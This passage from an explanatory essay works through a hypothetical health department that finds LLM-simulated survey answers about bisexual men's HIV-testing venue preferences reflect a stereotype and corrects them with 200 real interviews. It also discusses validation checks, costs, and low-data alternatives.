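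Next it runs its draft questionnaire on the simulated men and finds two mistakes. One question assumes that everybody has a single partner, and anyone who ticks "married" skips the questions about male partners. Staff can confirm both mistakes by reading the form. They fix them and try the new version on eight real men. These men also point out, as the simulated men had not, that nobody will answer it honestly on a phone their wife might pick up.

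Of the simulated men, 70 percent say they would take a test at an LGBTQ venue. The figure falls to 35 percent when the department removes the word "bisexual" from the personas but keeps the description of behavior. The word may call up a stereotype of a man who is open about his sexuality and active in the community, or real men who use the word may prefer those venues. The department has a good hypothesis, but it can't tell which explanation is right without asking real men.

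| Check | Can the department pass it without new interviews? |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire works | Mostly, with a few trial respondents |
| The result survives a change of prompt or model | It can run the check, but the 70 percent fails it |
| The model matches existing surveys of men with male and female partners | Partly, because these are national, contain few such men and may be in the training text |
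| The model matches local men's choice of venue | No |
| Members can't pick out the simulated answers as an outsider's | No, since they need real answers to compare |
| The sample includes men who keep their sexuality private | No, and interviews will only partly fix it |

So the department pays for 200 interviews at $150 each, or $30,000. Recruiting only through LGBTQ organizations would be easiest, but it would tilt the human sample the same way as the stereotype. The department therefore also recruits through clinics and a general survey panel, and asks participants to invite other men they know. Of the men interviewed, 25 percent say they would use an LGBTQ venue and 60 percent a pharmacy. The margins of error are 6 to 7 points without allowing for the mixed recruitment, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

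Now it can work out how many fewer men would have taken a test if it had relied on the stereotype. Suppose the city has 10,000 of these men, and spending the whole $300,000 on one kind of place leads a tenth of the men who would go there to take a test.

| Plan | Men tested |
|---|---|
| LGBTQ venues, as the simulation predicts | 700 |
| LGBTQ venues, in reality | 250 |
| Pharmacies, with the $270,000 left after the interviews | about 540 |

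The interviews took a tenth of the budget and more than doubled the number of men tested.

Without them, the department might never have found out. It would have evaluated the program by asking the men who came, and most of them would have said an LGBTQ venue suited them well. The evaluation would have left out the 7,500 men who would never go there. Many of those men probably tell nobody about their male partners, and so have the least chance of hearing about testing from friends.

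A different stereotype could cause other harm. If the simulated men had described many partners and little caution, the department might have put up posters warning bisexual men to behave more responsibly, which could have spread the stereotype to everyone else in the city who read them.

After the interviews, the department could still use the simulation to make its estimates more precise, but would probably gain little, as in the earlier example of prediction-powered inference. The pharmacy plan passes the standard's strictest test because the interviews alone support it. Any report should state that 200 men answered and leave the simulated 70 percent out of the results.

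### When the alternative is no data at all

Many departments don't have $30,000 for interviews, and many never ask about bisexual men. Supporters of simulation can fairly say that, for these departments, the alternative to a simulated estimate is no estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites scholars who hope that models will help researchers study small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups.

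The reply has some merit because planners without data still make plans, using figures for all men or their own idea of what bisexual men are like. A staff member's stereotype may be worse than a model's. A department could test this by having staff write down their guesses before seeing the simulated answers, then comparing both with a few real interviews to see which came closer.

Simulation is likely to be least accurate for the populations that researchers most want to simulate, those that are hard to survey. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulated answers to be less accurate the more expensive a population is to reach. They call this likely, not proven. It makes sense, since people who rarely answer surveys may also leave less text for a model to learn from. Where real groups differ only a little, the average for all men may be a better guess than a simulation. It is free to use,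 and it beat the models in Ratto's tests.

Even when no data exist, it is also usually possible to ask some people. If the true figure were 70 percent, the chance that only 5 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen men would prefer an LGBTQ venue is about 1 in 23,000. Twenty conversations are too few for a good estimate but can be enough to rule out a very bad one. For $3,000, the department would have learned that the simulation was far off, even if the 20 men were only roughly typical.

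In some places even 20 interviews are impossible, because a man who admits to sex with men could go to prison. The department might then use a simulation to draft questions for the doctors and charity workers who already treat these men in confidence. If it has to act before it hears from them, it should start with a small, reversible step, such as offering free tests at two pharmacies and two clinics, and count the people who come.

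It should also leave the estimate blank in planning documents, because entering "70 percent" would remove a reason to ask for money to find the figure.
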